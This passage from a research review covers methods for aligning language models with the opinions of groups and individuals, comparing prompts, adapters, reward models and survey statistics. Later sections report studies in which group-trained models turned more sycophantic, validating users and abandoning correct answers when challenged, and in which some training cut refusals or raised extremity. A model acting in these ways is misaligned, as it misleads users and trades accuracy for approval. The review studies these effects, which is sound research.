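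The simplest method is *best-of-n sampling*, which Zhao, Dang and Grover suggested for GPO. The language model drafts n responses, and the system returns the one with the highest personal reward. Barreto and colleagues used up to 40 responses per prompt, and their personal model's choice beat the ordinary model's more often as n grew. The features of a response don't depend on the person, so if many people ask the same question, the system can compute each draft's features once and rank the same drafts differently for each person. However, best-of-n sampling can't return a response that the language model never drafts.

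Ma and colleagues compared best-of-16 sampling with reinforcement learning, using six general reward models and a small language model. They scored how well the responses met people's criteria, from 0 to 1. The original model averaged about 0.14. Best-of-16 sampling raised this to between 0.18 and 0.23 with every reward model. Reinforcement learning produced averages from 0.08 to 0.33, and with two of the six reward models the trained model scored lower than the original. The researchers had turned off the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which probably made these drops more likely.

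More accurate reward models don't guarantee better behaviour. The reward model that did worst on Ma and colleagues' benchmark, with 49% to 59% accuracy, gave the second-best results on both routes. The rank correlations between benchmark scores and later performance are only 0.26 and 0.37, and with six models these could easily be due to chance, although the paper calls the benchmark a faithful predictor of later performance. Kalra and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a simulated kitchen with four possible tasks. Without raters' identities, their reward model predicted 72% of users' choices, but the robots trained on it completed the preferred task only about 5% of the time. With identities, the reward model predicted 78% of choices and the robots completed the preferred task 66% of the time.

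### The default for people who have given no feedback

Someone who hasn't compared any responses usually gets the ordinary reward model, so it matters whose opinions that model favours. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, put the questions from OpinionQA to seven open reward models, converted each model's scores for the answers into probabilities, and compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 American groups. The models' opinions were closest to those of people from the South and people with less formal education, and further from those of some religious groups and people with strong political views. The order of the groups by closeness was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

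The choice of reward model made more difference than the choice of group. On PRISM, overall similarity to the respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. These figures depend partly on how widely each model spreads its scores. A model whose scores are close together gives nearly equal probabilities, which can look fairly representative without reflecting anybody's views. Most of the data date from 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

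Yang also added a description of a demographic group to the reward models' input, in three formats. The effects were very small, and in most cases the models matched the group better without the description. Group descriptions therefore aren't a dependable substitute for personal feedback, at least with reward models that haven't been trained to use them.

### Personal feedback and group averages

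If 60% of a group prefers detailed answers and 40% prefers short ones, a reward model trained for the group can satisfy at most 60% of its members on that point. A personal reward model does better if it identifies a person's preference correctly more than 60% of the time. If the group is split 90 to 10, it has to be right more than 90% of the time, and none of the methods above came close to that with real people. Fitting individuals can therefore help most where a group is divided. Barreto and colleagues' theory similarly implies that a pooled model generally needs less data when people agree.

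A system can also combine the two, starting from the group's average and updating it with each choice. Suppose that 75% of the time, everyone chooses the kind of answer they prefer, and a new user picks the short answer several times in a row. The table shows the probability, according to Bayes' rule, that this user prefers detailed answers.

| Short answers chosen | Group split 90 to 10 | Group split 60 to 40 |
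|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 14% |
| 3 | 25% | 5% |

In the united group, a person who chooses a short answer once is more likely to have made a slip than to have unusual taste, and the group's average keeps the system's estimate from changing too much. In the divided group, one choice is enough to change the system's best guess. VPL similarly penalizes moving away from a starting distribution, but it uses the same one for everybody, whereas a developer could give each group its own.

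How much this would help depends on how well the group predicts its members' tastes. Hu and Collier found that personal details explain little of the variation in how people rate texts, so for many subjects a group's average would predict a member's tastes only slightly better than the average of everyone. It also makes more work for unusual members. In the united group, somebody who prefers short answers has to choose them three times before the system's best guess is right, while a typical member gets suitable answers from the start.

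## How much of the opinion gap does training close, and at what cost in data?

Researchers have rarely tested prompting and group-conditioned training on the same model, groups and questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) does so with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and a newer version of OpinionGPT built on it. It covers ten groups: men, women, people over 30, old people, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, Middle Easterners, liberals and conservatives. Each group had a persona prompt and an adapter. The German persona prompt was an instruction to answer as "a person born and raised in the Federal Republic of Germany". The German adapter was trained on r/AskAGerman, and its prompt didn't name the group.

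### Answers to single questions

The researchers asked each version of the model 193 questions from the World Values Survey 500 times and compared its answers with those of real people in the group. The adapters came closer than the persona prompts for eight of the ten groups. The average distance from people's answers was 0.198 for the adapters and 0.219 for the prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

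This advantage is about as large as the effect of changing the sampling temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, which makes a model's answers more varied, reduced the prompts' distance from 0.235 to 0.213. The adapters' distance was still lower at every temperature tested, by 0.012 to 0.021.

The persona prompts tended to make answers too uniform, while the adapters' answers were often more varied than the group's own. In 98 of the 1,930 combinations of group and question, the prompted model gave the same answer every time, compared with 25 for the adapters. Some of the adapters' extra variety may come from the order of the options rather than from opinions. Reversing the order moved the average answer by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers used each order half the time. The adapters also gave more unusable answers, as many as 14% for liberals.

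The survey groups only roughly match the subreddits. For example, r/AskALiberal probably reflects American politics, while Williams and colleagues counted survey respondents as liberal if they placed themselves clearly on the left.

### Opinions that go together

A model can match a group on every question and still get wrong which opinions go together. For example, if half of a group supports higher taxes and half supports more public spending, a model could match both figures but be wrong about how many people support both.

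| | Survey | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Supports both | 40% | 25% |
| Supports higher taxes only | 10% | 25% |
| Supports more spending only | 10% | 25% |
| Supports neither | 40% | 25% |

In both columns, 50% support each policy, so the opinion gap is zero on both questions. But in the survey, most people who support one policy also support the other (a correlation of 0.6), while the model's two answers are unrelated. Anyone who used the model to estimate how many people support both policies would get 25% instead of 40%.

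Williams and colleagues tested for a similar failure across groups. They took each group's average answer to each of the 175 questions with ordered answers, then calculated how strongly each pair of questions correlated across the ten groups. They compared the model's 15,225 correlations with the survey's, and did the same with averages for 12 broad topics. A score of 1 means the model's pattern of correlations matches the survey's perfectly.

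| | Match on pairs of questions | Match on pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT adapters | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Survey averages, shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One random half of the survey against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The prompts did slightly better than the adapters here, but both were far closer to the shuffled data than to the ceiling.

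A model that got every group's average exactly right would score 1 on this test, so the low scores come from errors in the averages, which can be small. For example, two groups might average 0.50 and 0.54 on one question and 0.40 and 0.44 on another, so the second group is higher on both. A model that swaps the two figures for the second question is off by at most 0.04, but it reverses the relationship between the questions.

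The prompts' advantage is uncertain. The adapters came slightly closer to the actual size of the correlations between pairs of questions, with a typical error of 0.638 compared with 0.679 for the prompts. The margins of error cover only the randomness in the models' answers, and a different set of ten groups might have changed the ranking. Williams and colleagues suggest that separate adapters may diverge, whereas all the persona prompts use the same weights. An adapter that picks higher numbers on every question, as one of Czolgowski and Iyasele's seemed to do, would also make unrelated questions look related.

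Survey percentages don't show which answers came from the same person, so training on them can't teach a model that. Huang, Li and Shao (2026) measured the effect of this in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 28,268 people's answers to questions about personal values from the European Social Survey, one question at a time. In countries left out of training, the error on single questions fell from 0.084 to 0.014. They also measured *Cronbach's alpha*, which is high when people who agree with one of several related statements tend to agree with the others. The model's alpha was off by 0.625 before training and still off by 0.493 afterwards.

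The solution combines two models. The first learns the percentages for each question. The second trains on complete questionnaires and predicts each answer from the person's earlier ones. The second model generates complete questionnaires, and the system changes how often it uses each one until the percentages match the first model's. In the tax example, suppose the second model generates "both" 50% of the time, "neither" 30%, and each single policy 10%. Support for each policy would then be 60% instead of 50%. Reweighting the questionnaires brings the shares to about 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, which match the survey.

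This reduced the error in Cronbach's alpha to 0.028 without increasing the error on single questions. In a test on new questions after training on only 1,000 people's questionnaires, the error was 0.066, compared with 0.406 for training on one question at a time. The method therefore needs data from fairly few people, but it must include their individual records, which published survey results often leave out.

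### The methods side by side

The table summarises what each method needs and what it achieved. It gives the share of the gap closed only where a sampling floor exists for the same groups and questions.

| Method | Data from each group | Cost of a new group | Access to weights | Compute | Result and metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group label in the prompt | None | A phrase | None | No training | Lee and colleagues: total variation distance fell from 0.216 to 0.197 |
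| Personas from survey answers | People's answers to at least 40% of the target survey | The same again | None | No training, longer prompts | Lee and colleagues: 5% to 15% closer than the label, by total variation |
| Shared survey adapter | Percentages for 3,229 questions | A label, if the training surveys already cover its members | Must change them | One run for all groups | Suh and colleagues: 41% to 49% of the gap closed, by Wasserstein distance |
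| Adapter for each community | 10,000 to 20,000 posts with replies | A new run | Must change them | One run per group | Williams and colleagues: 0.198, compared with 0.219 for a persona prompt, mostly by Wasserstein distance |
| DPO adapter for each group | 13,500 to 28,170 preference pairs | A new run | Must change them | One run per group | Zhao, Xiao and colleagues: scored on modal answers only |
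| Preference training on votes | About 7,300 pairs per subreddit | New pairs and more training | Must change them | One run per domain | Kumar and colleagues: people chose its responses 46.5% of the time and ordinary DPO's 37.1% |
| GPO | Answers to 15 or 20 questions | The same again, with no training | Must read internal vectors | One small module, trained once | Zhao, Dang and Grover: distance as low as 0.054, as one minus similarity |
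| GDPO | Dialogues on 162 to 469 questions | A new run | Must change them | One run per country | Yao and colleagues: Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.068 to 0.087 for Pythia, compared with 0.122 to 0.137 after supervised fine-tuning |
| Mixture of reward models | Choices, with a record of who made each | New choices and retraining | Must change them | Several reward models, then reinforcement learning | Chakraborty and colleagues: win rates only |
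| Personal reward model | A few choices from each person | The same for each new person | None for the language model, if it only ranks drafts | One reward model, trained once | Zhang, Yuan and colleagues: 1.4 to 3.6 points more accurate than an ordinary reward model on PRISM |

The last column doesn't allow a fair ranking of the methods because the metrics differ, and even metrics with similar names can differ. For instance, the Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so if the divergence falls 75%, from 0.16 to 0.04, the distance falls only 50%, from 0.40 to 0.20. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state which of the two they report.

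The share of the gap that training closes depends just as much on the starting model. On OpinionQA, Suh and colleagues' training closed 47% of the gap for the base version of Llama-2-7B and 72% for the chat version. The chat version started much further from the groups' opinions, but after training the two versions were almost equally close to them.

Several of the results measure which response a judge preferred, or how often a model predicted a person's choice, rather than an opinion gap. A method can do well on these tests and still misstate how many members of a group hold each view.

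### Giving prompting and training the same information

In most of these comparisons, the prompt contains far less information than the training data. A label is a few words, while the shared survey adapter learns from thousands of questions. Prompts with examples usually contain a small sample of the available data, such as the 15 or 20 people's answers in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026). If training does better in such a comparison, the reason may be the extra data rather than the change in the weights.

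Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, came closer to an equal test. One of their methods had a language model summarise each person's past survey answers as a persona for the prompt, and the other fine-tuned a model on everybody's past answers. They used four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, to predict the average answer to three questions. The table shows the gap between the predicted and real averages as a percentage of the real average.

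| Method | Daily calories | Standard of living compared with parents | Rating of Supreme Court justices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics in the prompt | 88% | 48% | 31% | 56% |
| Persona from past answers | 82% | 50% | 20% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on past answers | 7% | 34% | 63% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on SubPOP | 181% | 45% | 33% | 86% |

Fine-tuning on past answers did best on average, mainly because of the calories question, the only one people had answered before. Reusing their earlier answers to it gave an error of 8%. On the Supreme Court question, the persona did much better than fine-tuning on past answers. SubPOP's training did worst on calories, which is understandable because it teaches a model to choose among lettered options, not to list what somebody ate. Matching the real average is also weak evidence, since random answers to the standard-of-living question came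 within 2.3% of it, closer than any of the four methods.

The form of a model's output can matter more than whether the model was trained. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used 74 South Koreans' ratings of 36 claims about COVID-19 to predict the ratings of 1,392 others. An adapter trained on all 74 people's ratings, which gave its answers as text, did worse on every main measure than a prompt with no examples that asked about one claim at a time. When the researchers replaced the text answers with a small classifier trained along with the adapter, the trained model did best on most measures. One measure was how much more accurate each person rated true claims than false ones. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.17 for the first adapter, 0.31 for the prompt and 0.37 for the adapter with the classifier. Prompts with examples included answers from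 only five of the 74 people, so their comparison with the adapters was unequal.

The strongest test of this kind is the preregistered Baltimore study, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* In July 2026, before the city's annual survey began, the researchers recorded predictions from GPT-4.1 and two versions of it fine-tuned on earlier years of the survey. The predictions covered 22 questions that weren't in the 2025 survey. Each of the 1,271 prompts described one 2025 participant, including that person's answers to 258 questions.

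With so much information in the prompt, fine-tuning added little. For ranking the questions by how differently city and county residents answered, the original model had a correlation of 0.88, and the fine-tuned versions had 0.89 and 0.75. For differences between Black and white residents, the original model had 0.68, and the fine-tuned versions had 0.71 and 0.66. Fine-tuning clearly helped only with ranking the questions by how much answers varied, where the original model's correlation was 0.31.

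None of the three models reproduced people's opinion distributions well. In a statistical test, the original model's answers differed from people's on 20 of the 22 questions, and the two fine-tuned versions' answers differed on 21 and 22. The original model had 85% of its simulated residents saying they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real residents. Ranking questions by how much they divide two groups is therefore much easier than matching the groups' percentages.

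Imam's results for Claude Opus 5.5 also suggest that prompting works much better when the prompt contains more information. The case for training on survey percentages is still good for small open-weight models, but nobody has shown that training the strongest models this way beats giving them the same data in a prompt.

### How many people a group needs

Whatever the method, the group's true opinions are known only from a sample. If a share p of a group holds a view and a survey reaches n members at random, the standard error of the estimated share is

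SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

About 95% of samples give a share within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. Halving the error requires surveying four times as many people.

| | 50 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error when the true share is 50% | 7.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Range that covers 95% of samples | 36% to 64% | 47% to 53% |
| Chance that a 55% majority looks like a minority | 20% | Under 0.1% |
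| Average error on a yes-or-no question, as a distance | 0.056 | 0.013 |

If a group splits 55 to 45 on a question, a model trained on a sample of 50 people would learn the wrong most common answer one time in five. Asking the same 50 people more questions helps only partly, because if they lean further left than the group, they will do so on most political questions.

The last row explains why the sampling floor is so high for small groups. In Suh and colleagues' data, the floor for Muslims was almost as high as the best trained model's average distance across all groups. A model that close to Muslims' recorded answers would have almost no measurable room to improve. Larger surveys lower the floor slowly. Atheists made up 0.6% of one of the surveys; at that rate, a survey of 10,000 people would include 60 atheists, and reaching 1,000 would take about 167,000 people. Weighting the answers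 to correct for who took part usually increases the sampling error further.

Small samples can also make a model's answers too uniform. Skobelev and colleagues show mathematically that random error in what a model learns raises the chance that two of its answers match, unless a systematic error offsets it. In the made-up group that splits 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, two answers match about 32% of the time. A model that reproduced the percentages from a sample of ten members would give matching answers 38% of the time on average, because small samples overcount some answers and miss others. With 50 members, it would do so 33% of the time.

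Wu and Bodhwani suggest stabilising the estimates for small groups by using data from related groups, and reporting how many people each estimate is based on. They also recommend testing models on questions where groups hardly differ. A model that shows a false difference on these questions exaggerates how distinct the group is, even if it does well on divisive questions.

### Training on answers or just counting them

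A developer who collects a group's answers to a question already has an estimate of its opinion on that question, with no model involved. Krsteski and colleagues studied how to combine such answers with a model's predictions. In simplified form, their estimate is

estimate = λ × (average prediction for everyone) + average of (answer − λ × prediction) for the people surveyed

The constant λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. Suppose a model predicts 70% support for a policy in the whole population and 72% among 100 people surveyed, of whom 60% actually support it. With λ at 1, the estimate is 60 + (70 − 72), or 58%. With λ at 0.3, it is 60 + 0.3 × (70 − 72), or 59.4%, which is very close to the survey result.

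With 100 people's answers and λ chosen from the data, the average error fell to between 3% and 5% for all four methods in the earlier table. Most of the accuracy came from the human answers, although Krsteski and colleagues present the result as a success for combining models with human data. The chosen λ averaged only 0.05 to 0.3 on the three questions, and adding the model's predictions made the estimates as precise as a survey of about 101 to 107 people instead of 100.

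The researchers then divided 1,000 answers about diet between training a model and correcting its predictions. The error was lowest with 200 answers for training and 800 for correction. But correction fixes only the average for the question people answered. It doesn't change the model's responses, so the researchers recommend using all the answers for fine-tuning if the model will answer further questions.

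Correcting the population's average can also worsen the estimate for a group. In the diet survey, it lowered the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised the error for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

### Views that raters never see

A large preference dataset can also include too few people from each country to measure opinion there. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links 1,500 people's ratings of responses from 21 language models to a profile of each person, so researchers can use it to study both individuals and groups. The participants come from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country. With 20 people, the 95% range for an evenly split opinion is 28% to 72%, so researchers can't learn much from PRISM about most individual countries.

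Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset, is much larger, with almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. Wu and Bodhwani use it to illustrate that people can't choose a view if none of the candidate responses expresses it. A dataset can therefore include very different people and still record a narrow range of opinions.

Suppose 30% of a group holds view C, but the model that writes the candidate responses expresses C only 2% of the time. If a rater sees four independent candidates, the chance that at least one expresses C is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. In the other 92% of cases, people who hold view C have to pick the response they dislike least, and that choice goes into the data as their preference. Recruiting more raters from the group would only measure those second choices more precisely.

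Community Alignment dealt with this by having models write deliberately varied candidates. Opinion surveys have less of this problem because they usually list options for several sides of an issue, but respondents still can't choose an option that the questionnaire leaves out.

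## What else changes when a model is trained for one group?

The same weights produce a model's survey answers, factual answers and personal advice, so training for a group's opinions can also change behaviour that the training wasn't meant to affect. The opinion gap doesn't measure these *off-target changes*. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, from August 2026, Zhao and colleagues measured both the gap and the off-target changes. They steered four models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B) toward 13 American groups defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. They tried a one-line prompt, supervised fine-tuning and DPO separately for each model and group, which made 156 steered models.

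### Equal budgets and unequal gains

The researchers rewrote OpinionQA's questions as messages someone might send a chatbot, and had another model write short replies arguing for each answer. For groups that differ on the same attribute, such as men and women, they used the same training questions and the same number of preference pairs. They then counted how often the model favoured the group's most common answer on 265 new questions.

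A model could improve on this test only by moving toward answers that are popular with everybody, so Zhao and colleagues looked separately at questions where two groups' most common answers differ. They compared how often a group's own model picked that group's most common answer with how often a model steered for a different group picked it.

| | Untrained | Prompted | Fine-tuned | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
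| Model steered for the group | 29.1% | 30.2% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| Model steered for a different group | 29.1% | 28.2% | 30.3% | 28.0% |

With DPO, the first figure rose and the second fell slightly, so the models learned something specific to their groups. The difference was largest for political parties and smallest for marital status. Fine-tuning raised both figures, so a small part of its improvement probably came from learning answers that are popular in general.

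The prompt hardly helped, but it was weak. It described the *user* as, say, a Republican, without instructing the model to answer as a Republican would. Zhao and colleagues treat its result as a minimum for what a label can do, not as a fair comparison with training.

Equal amounts of training didn't produce equal improvements. The next table gives the share of all test questions on which the models favoured the group's most common answer, averaged over the four models.

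| Group | Untrained | After DPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 53.4% | 12.9 |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 41.7% | 6.8 |
| Women | 39.0% | 48.2% | 9.2 |
| Men | 40.8% | 43.6% | 2.8 |
| Never married | 40.3% | 49.1% | 8.8 |
| Married or living with a partner | 40.0% | 44.9% | 4.9 |

Every group gained, but Democrats' lead over Republicans doubled, and women overtook men. Differences by education and income were too small to distinguish from chance.

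One possible reason for the political difference is that these models already leaned left, which would make them harder to train toward Republican answers. The researchers caution that unequal gains aren't necessarily unfair, because groups differ in how much their members agree with each other.

### Changes in how a model treats its users

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Preference training is a known cause of it, and training on a group's favourite answers is a concentrated form of preference training. Zhao and colleagues measured it in three ways:

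- The models responded to 200 Reddit posts by people describing a personal conflict in which other Reddit users had judged the author to be in the wrong. A judge model rated each response from 1 to 5 for how far it validated the author, how indirect it was, and how fully it accepted the author's framing of the conflict.
- They answered about 1,000 factual questions, with and without a hint from the user about the answer, which was sometimes misleading.
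- They answered another 1,000 questions and then faced the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

None of these inputs named a group, and the trained models had no label in their prompts. The researchers also removed posts that revealed the author's demographics. People who checked 120 of the remaining posts could infer the author's politics in only one, but could infer gender in 18% and marital status in another 18%.

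Training raised validation in three of the four models trained for Democrats and lowered it in all four trained for Republicans. After DPO, validation averaged 2.93 in the Democratic models and 2.66 in the Republican ones. The Democratic models also gave up a correct answer less often when challenged, on 10% of questions compared with 13% for the Republican models.

One example suggests where the difference in validation comes from. A man had left work for five hours while his 92-year-old grandmother was in hospital, and his supervisor later accused him of taking advantage. The Democratic version of OLMo wrote that he was "not the bad guy" and blamed the employer. The Republican version pointed out that most workplaces have rules about time off. The most similar question in both training sets was whether people had reduced their working hours to balance work and family. Most Democrats answered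 yes, and most Republicans answered no.

On this reading, the models applied a view about work and family to a personal dispute, which isn't the same as flattery. Zhao and colleagues also make this point, though finding a similar training question doesn't prove that it caused the reply. Either way, an operator who offered one model to Democrats and another to Republicans would be giving them different personal advice as well as different political opinions.

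A single sycophancy score would miss much of this. If training raised validation by one standard deviation and lowered acceptance of the user's framing by the same amount, the average change would be zero even though the model's behavior had changed in two ways. In the experiment, the average shift was twice as large when direction was ignored as when positive and negative shifts could cancel. If an auditor passed every model whose average shift was under a quarter of a standard deviation, nine of the 52 DPO models would pass despite having shifted by more than a full standard deviation on at least one measure.

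Only the shifts in validation and in the two measures of how models respond to a challenge differed between groups by more than chance would explain. Shifts in the other four measures depended mainly on which model the researchers had started from.

### Fine-tuning compared with DPO

DPO improved the match with the group more than fine-tuning did in 83% of the 52 combinations of four models and 13 groups, and it generally changed the models less in other ways.

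| | Prompt | Fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 2.52 | 2.80 |
| Indirectness (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 1.93 | 3.33 |
| Acceptance of the user's framing (1 to 5) | 4.45 | 4.64 | 4.41 |
| Accuracy lost to misleading hints | 4.1 points | 7.6 points | 5.1 points |
| Correct answers dropped after a challenge, as a share of questions | 13.0% | 13.7% | 12.2% |

Fine-tuning made all 52 models more direct, by over a point on the five-point scale. The researchers don't count this as a harm, and it may be an improvement. Losing accuracy to misleading hints is clearly a harm, but the loss varied widely around the average between models. OLMo models lost 11.9 points of accuracy after fine-tuning and 4.2 after DPO, while Llama models did slightly better after fine-tuning than after DPO.

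Zhao and colleagues suggest that DPO changed less because its loss ties the model to a frozen copy of the starting model. The training data could also explain this. Every reply, preferred or rejected, followed instructions to argue for one view in a few sentences without hedging. Fine-tuning on the preferred replies teaches that bluntness along with the opinion. In DPO, both replies in a pair are equally blunt, so bluntness doesn't distinguish them. Fine-tuning also used twice DPO's learning rate, which could explain some of the difference.

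The researchers trained each adapter with a single random seed, so they can't say how much another run would differ, though the agreement across four models is somewhat reassuring. All four models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and all the groups are American. The study also shows an association rather than a mechanism, because the groups' data differ in more than the label, for example in how closely members agree. Zhao and colleagues suggest training on random sets of respondents as a control, but they didn't run it. If those models shifted just as much, the shifts would have little to do with demographic groups.

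### Neutral conversations and subliminal transfer

Zhao and colleagues trained on explicit opinions, but a group might also influence a model through data that contain no opinions. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues set up a model to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. A second model trained on those sequences came to prefer owls too, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. If people's choices between chatbot responses worked the same way, a company that hired raters in one country could train that country's political views into its model without noticing.

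Researchers at Stanford tested this with PRISM's rated conversations. They used only conversations on neutral subjects and built about 600 preference pairs from the ratings of people in each of four countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They then trained a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on each country's pairs with DPO and compared the four models' answers with international survey results.

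The models showed no reliable sign that opinions had transferred. If they had, each model should have matched its own country better than the other countries. The American and British models did so by about 0.02 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, but the Mexican and Chilean models matched their own countries worse, by 0.016 and 0.033. All four differences are within their margins of error. Every model was closest to American and British opinion, which probably reflects the model they all started from.

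The researchers reported small differences in style. For instance, the American model used more colons and the British model used more question marks. But only three of 22 stylistic features differed reliably, and about one would be expected to differ by chance. A classifier using all 22 features identified which model had written a text 52.7% of the time. Always guessing "American" would have been right 51.7% of the time, so this is very weak evidence of a recognisable national style.

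The null result is reassuring about small datasets, but it doesn't rule out the effect in general. The model was tiny, and there were 600 pairs per country, compared with at least 13,500 per group for Zhao and colleagues. Each pair also compared a person's highest-rated response with their lowest-rated one. People in different countries may often agree about such clear-cut cases, which would leave few national differences for the model to learn.

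### From one political topic to others

Consistently one-sided training data have much wider effects, even when the subject is narrow. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* describes versions of GPT-4.1 trained on 200 answers about economics, written in dry academic prose from either a right-leaning or a left-leaning position. The answers were factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. After training, the models' responses also shifted right or left on topics such as criminal justice and the environment, and even everyday matters such as holiday planning.

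The researchers used leading prompts to probe for hard-right and hard-left views, and a judge model scored how extreme the responses were, from 0 to 1. Some responses were extreme, including claims that genes explain racial differences in IQ and arguments for political violence.

| Training data | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
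| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The model trained on right-leaning economics became more extreme on both sets of prompts. A shift in ideology alone can't explain that, so training may also have made the model more likely to go along with a leading question. A model trained on 100 answers recommending country music and similar choices scored 0.65 on the hard-right prompts. The effect also appeared in the open-weight Gemma-3, and mixing in generic training data didn't remove it.

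A developer might welcome some of this spread. Suh and colleagues want a model trained on a group's known opinions to predict its opinions on new topics. But real groups don't always agree with one political side on every issue. A religious community might favour generous welfare spending and oppose abortion, and a model trained only on its economic answers could give it other left-wing views that most members reject.

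Limiting the spread to unrelated topics is difficult. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, traced the spread to particular neurons in four models. Inhibiting these neurons during fine-tuning kept the intended change but reduced the spread by only 20% on average.

Training a model for a community doesn't always have the political effects people expect. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared Gemma 3 with three versions that other developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian speakers, using ten disputed claims about the war in Ukraine, such as the denial of atrocities at Bucha. When the questions were in Russian, a Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most firmly. With so few models, each trained on different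 data, the study can't establish the cause, but the results are a good reason to test an adapted model's accuracy rather than infer it from the intended audience.

### Accuracy, refusals and toxicity

Losses on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning are mostly small. The economics and music training changed GPT-4.1's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by at most one percentage point. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train eight models for each of 15 values, such as empathy, honesty and privacy. Scores on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, hardly changed. The study trained models for values rather than groups, but any group's preferences favour some values over others.

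Adilazuarda and colleagues report less stable results for their cultural adapters. Llama-3.1-8B scored 35.1 on MMLU before training and an average of 33.6 afterwards, but the adapter for the United States scored 23.0 and the one for Bangladesh 48.7. The instruction-tuned version fell from 45.4 to 42.8. (The paper's text describes this as an improvement, but its table shows a decline.)

The researchers call this interference with factual knowledge, although the size of the swings suggests that much of it concerns the form of the answers. Survey answers from Bangladesh can't teach a model chemistry, but they might teach it to answer multiple-choice questions in the expected format. In another of their results that fits this explanation, Gemma-2-9B scored 8 after training on descriptions of cultural norms alone, and 65 when the training also included survey answers and Wikipedia articles.

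Refusals and tone change more than test scores do. When Arora and colleagues gave their models 500 harmful instructions, those trained for empathy, honesty or legality refused more often than before training, and those trained for violence or deception refused less often. Training for creativity reduced refusals the most. Training for any of the 15 values made the models more validating. In earlier work, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models to be warmer and found that they became more sycophantic and made more factual errors.

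Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on groups and toxicity in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts, and trained seven models on the ratings of one group at a time. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings produced responses that scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity, out of 100, than models trained on men's. Models trained on the ratings of liberals or white participants scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on the ratings of conservatives or Black participants, respectively.

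These differences appeared only in the quality being rated. Whether women or men rated toxicity made no significant difference to the models' emotional awareness, and which group rated emotional awareness made no significant difference to toxicity. Ali and colleagues conclude that group training has no unintended effects on unrelated qualities, but this result doesn't support so broad a claim. In another of their experiments, training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 7 points compared with no training, almost as much as the 8 points from training on emotional awareness itself. So training on one quality did affect the other, but by about the same amount whichever group supplied the ratings.

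The choice of group also mattered less than how the researchers combined the ratings. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 for training on the majority's rating.

### Is prompting safer?

Prompting has side effects too. *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) reports that personas built around values could steer GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model with safety training, into harmful responses. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the one-line prompt changed the sycophancy measures about as much as DPO did. The difference in validation between the Democratic and Republican versions was 0.26 with the prompt and 0.27 with DPO, although the prompt barely improved the match with either group's opinions. Some of this difference may be a response to what the prompt said about the user. Misleading hints, however, reduced the prompted models' accuracy the least.

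In some models, prompting has a larger effect than training. Without steering, Arora and colleagues' instruction-tuned models expressed a chosen value in about 3% of their responses. Training alone raised this to only about 4%, while an instruction to express the value raised it to between 16% and 54%. Their refusal results come from models given both the training and the instruction, so the instruction could explain much of the change in refusals.

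Examples in a prompt have milder effects than training on the same kind of data. When the GPT-4.1 researchers put five of their slanted answers in the prompt, the untrained model's responses moved in the same political direction as the trained model's, but less far. The comparison is uneven, since the trained model learned from up to 200 answers. Still, it suggests that a developer can try a few training examples in a prompt to see which way a model is likely to shift before training it.

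*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that the prompt and the fine-tuning each significantly changed models' scores on a popular political quiz, and that the effect of each depended on the other. Testing a trained model with only one prompt could therefore miss changes that appear with another.

The clearest advantage of a prompt is that its side effects end when someone removes it. Usually only the operator can switch off an adapter. While it is on, it affects every request, including medical questions and homework unrelated to the group.

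## Would separate models for separate groups fragment AI behaviour?

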